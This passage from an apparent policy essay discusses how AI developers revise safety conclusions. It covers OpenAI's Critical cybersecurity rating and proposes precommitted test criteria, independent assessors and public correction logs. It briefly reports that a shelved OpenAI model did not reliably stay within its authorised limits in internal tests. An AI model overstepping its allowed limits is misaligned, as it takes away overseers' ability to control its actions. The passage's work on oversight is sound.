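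The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for the grades, which depend on judgement, than for the finding about commitments, which anyone can check by comparing old and new policies. Similar changes at four rival companies suggest a shared cause. Competition is a better explanation than defensiveness, because staff at all four are unlikely to have had the same earlier mistakes to defend.

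### When OpenAI reported bad news

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that companies don't always play down danger. In August it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated any model Critical.

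Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The decision on GPT-6.1 is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. It gave up less with the Critical rating, because two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, with the full hacking abilities restricted to a small group of testers. Such a rating is also a sign to customers that the model is extremely capable. Both decisions came after the attack on Hugging Face, when concealing a dangerous result would have been especially risky for OpenAI.

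Neither decision required OpenAI to retract a public claim that the model was safe. They show that a company can accept bad news about a new model, which is easier than admitting it was wrong about one that millions of people already use. Anthropic came closer to such an admission when it corrected an answer about training after METR asked questions, but it did so before the final report came out.

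### Making it easier to change a conclusion

A developer can make it harder to change its standards after a test by deciding beforehand what each result will mean. For example, it might promise to repeat its biology and hacking tests whenever a new version of a model gains more than ten points on any of five named benchmarks. If Google had published such a rule, nobody would have needed to argue about whether Deep Think was a new model.

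Fixed criteria need someone to enforce them, as xAI's 50% threshold shows. They should specify which models they cover and who settles disputes about the wording. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle such a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. She would also like someone other than the companies to write the criteria, as in accounting, where a nonprofit board supervised by a US regulator sets the standards. Policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. An expert board could revise its rules more quickly than a legislature, but it would have to apply the new version only to later tests.

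Karnofsky's experience also suggests that if crossing a threshold has severe consequences, fixing the threshold in advance shifts the pressure onto the people who measure whether it has been crossed. Those people should therefore not be the ones who would have to explain a delay to investors.

It would also help if someone who did not write the earlier claim judged the new evidence. Staw's result supports this, and later research in a working organisation gave some conditional support to separating the two roles, but the failed replications make the benefit uncertain. The new assessor would also know less about the work, so the people who wrote the earlier claim should explain it but leave the conclusion to the assessor. An assessor from inside the company may still feel loyal to its earlier position.

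External reviewers can also become committed to their earlier conclusions. In three successive reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that risk was very low, so it had a record to defend when it returned in the autumn. It still reached a less reassuring view of one threshold. Developers could reduce the problem by changing reviewers every few years, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors. If several qualified reviewers were available, developers could also tell staff at the start that one of those reviewers would question the assessment, without saying which.

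Developers should also state what would make them withdraw a claim. If a model failed 300 attempts at a simulated attack, for example, the developer might say it would withdraw its claim if any tester gets the model to succeed more than once in 100 runs, or if new software around the model raises its score by ten points. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to tell the AI Office the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, but the public may never see those conditions. Publishing them would let outside testers know what to look for. It should also make a withdrawal less embarrassing, because the company would be doing what it had said it would do. Developers would still need to reconsider a claim when evidence appeared that their conditions didn't cover.

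Corrections also need to be public. A useful log would give the original claim, the new one, the date and the reason for the change, and would keep the old document available. Over time, readers could count how many mistakes a developer found itself and how many an outsider found first, which would give them some basis for choosing between 0.6 and 0.2 in the Bayesian example. An empty log would be hard to interpret, because the company could be very careful or could never check.

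Companies will keep such a log only if correcting a claim harms them no more than staying silent. California's SB 53 exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith, which should help. Regulators could also treat a prompt correction as a reason to reduce a penalty, and penalise a company more heavily if it knew a claim was wrong and didn't correct it.
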